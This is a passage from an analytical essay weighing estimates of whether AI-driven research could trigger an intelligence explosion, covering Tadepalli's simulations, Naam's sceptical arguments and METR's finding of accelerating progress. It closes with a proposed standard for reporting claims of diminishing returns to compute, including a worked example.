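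Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 tasks that professionals have timed. On these figures, each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software, because the model holds compute fixed.

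| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations cover only the range of published estimates.

Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the time horizon's true growth rate would remove almost none, although the time horizon gets far more public attention. For anticipating or preventing an explosion, the compute needed to reach a fixed score is therefore more useful to track than the time horizon.

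Unfortunately, it is also the number researchers know least about. Tadepalli's 0.92 combines four estimates. The most relevant one, 1.17 a year, comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, and would give a return of 1.36. Another, 0.09 a year, includes only algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, and would give a return of 0.10, far too low for an explosion.

The model omits compute for experiments, which could become the main bottleneck. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, and it excludes the possibility that AI takes over research completely. Tadepalli acknowledges all of these limitations.

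### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's four main arguments. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before. Faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money. And when Naam wrote in September 2026, there was no sign that progress was accelerating.

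The last argument is much weaker now that METR has found, in November, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by 4 to 9 to cause that, and by perhaps 10 to sustain it for several months. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year.

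METR's finding doesn't refute Naam's other arguments. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress, just as a nuclear pile with k below 1 still multiplies the neutrons fed into it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also points out that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI drove the gain.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring progress per year in one case and per dollar in the other. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop a further acceleration. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. Progress per year can accelerate while progress per dollar falls,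 provided spending grows quickly enough.

| Argument | Output it relies on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Performance per unit of hardware | A sudden jump is possible if returns are more than proportional |
| Forethought | Software efficiency gained per unit of research | Feedback could overcome diminishing returns |
| Tadepalli | Research per unit of compute, and share of research tasks AI can do | An explosion is plausible but uncertain |
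| Naam | Length of research tasks AI can do at OpenAI, and the pace of progress | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |
| Cotra | Yearly gain on Anthropic's capability index | AI already speeds up research greatly |

Naam's strongest evidence comes from everyday research work, which is closer to what matters for self-improvement than a capability index is. But his figures are for the loop as it works now, when people still do many of the tasks, while Tadepalli's condition is about where the loop is heading as AI takes over more of them. The loop could therefore become strong enough later even if it is too weak today.

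Smith now doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He is probably right for some decisions. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons, for example, has to prepare for them whether progress is exponential or faster. But the difference matters a great deal if a government needs five years to pass and enforce a law, because it determines how much warning there will be.

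### A standard for reporting returns

The common claim that "scaling has hit diminishing returns" can mean at least three things. It could mean that the elasticity is below 1, which may have been true from the beginning. It could mean that the elasticity has recently fallen, which can only be shown with measurements over two ranges of compute. Or it could mean that more compute is no longer worth its price, which also depends on what customers will pay.

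Someone who makes such a claim should state seven things. The table fills them in using the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, for a company considering a larger training run.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Training compute, in FLOP |
| What was held fixed | The algorithm, by comparing model sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families |
| Output unit | Length of task a model completes half the time, in human working time, mostly inferred from benchmark scores |
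| Range tested | About three orders of magnitude of compute |
| Elasticity within that range | About 0.45, and possibly lower at the top |
| Assumed link from score to value | Value is proportional to task length |
| Decision served | Whether to double the compute for the next training run |

The claim then becomes:

Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, whose training compute spans about three orders of magnitude, the tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate became about 37% longer with each doubling of compute. If value is proportional to task length, doubling the compute for the next training run would raise the model's value by about 37%.

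These returns are clearly diminishing, but whether the company should stop adding compute also depends on how much money the model brings in. If a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $10 billion over its lifetime, doubling the compute adds about $3.7 billion of value for another $1 billion. If it brings in only $2 billion, the same doubling adds about $0.7 billion and loses money.

An official deciding on chip exports could keep the first five rows and change the last two. The link to value might be that harm begins once a model can reliably complete a particular eight-hour task. The decision would be whether export limits delay that point long enough for defences to be ready.

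Others can also test the rewritten claim. If someone trained a larger model in one of these families with ten times the compute and the same algorithm, it should complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the tasks were only 1.5 times as long, the elasticity over that step would be log 1.5 / log 10, or 0.18, which would be evidence that returns had fallen.
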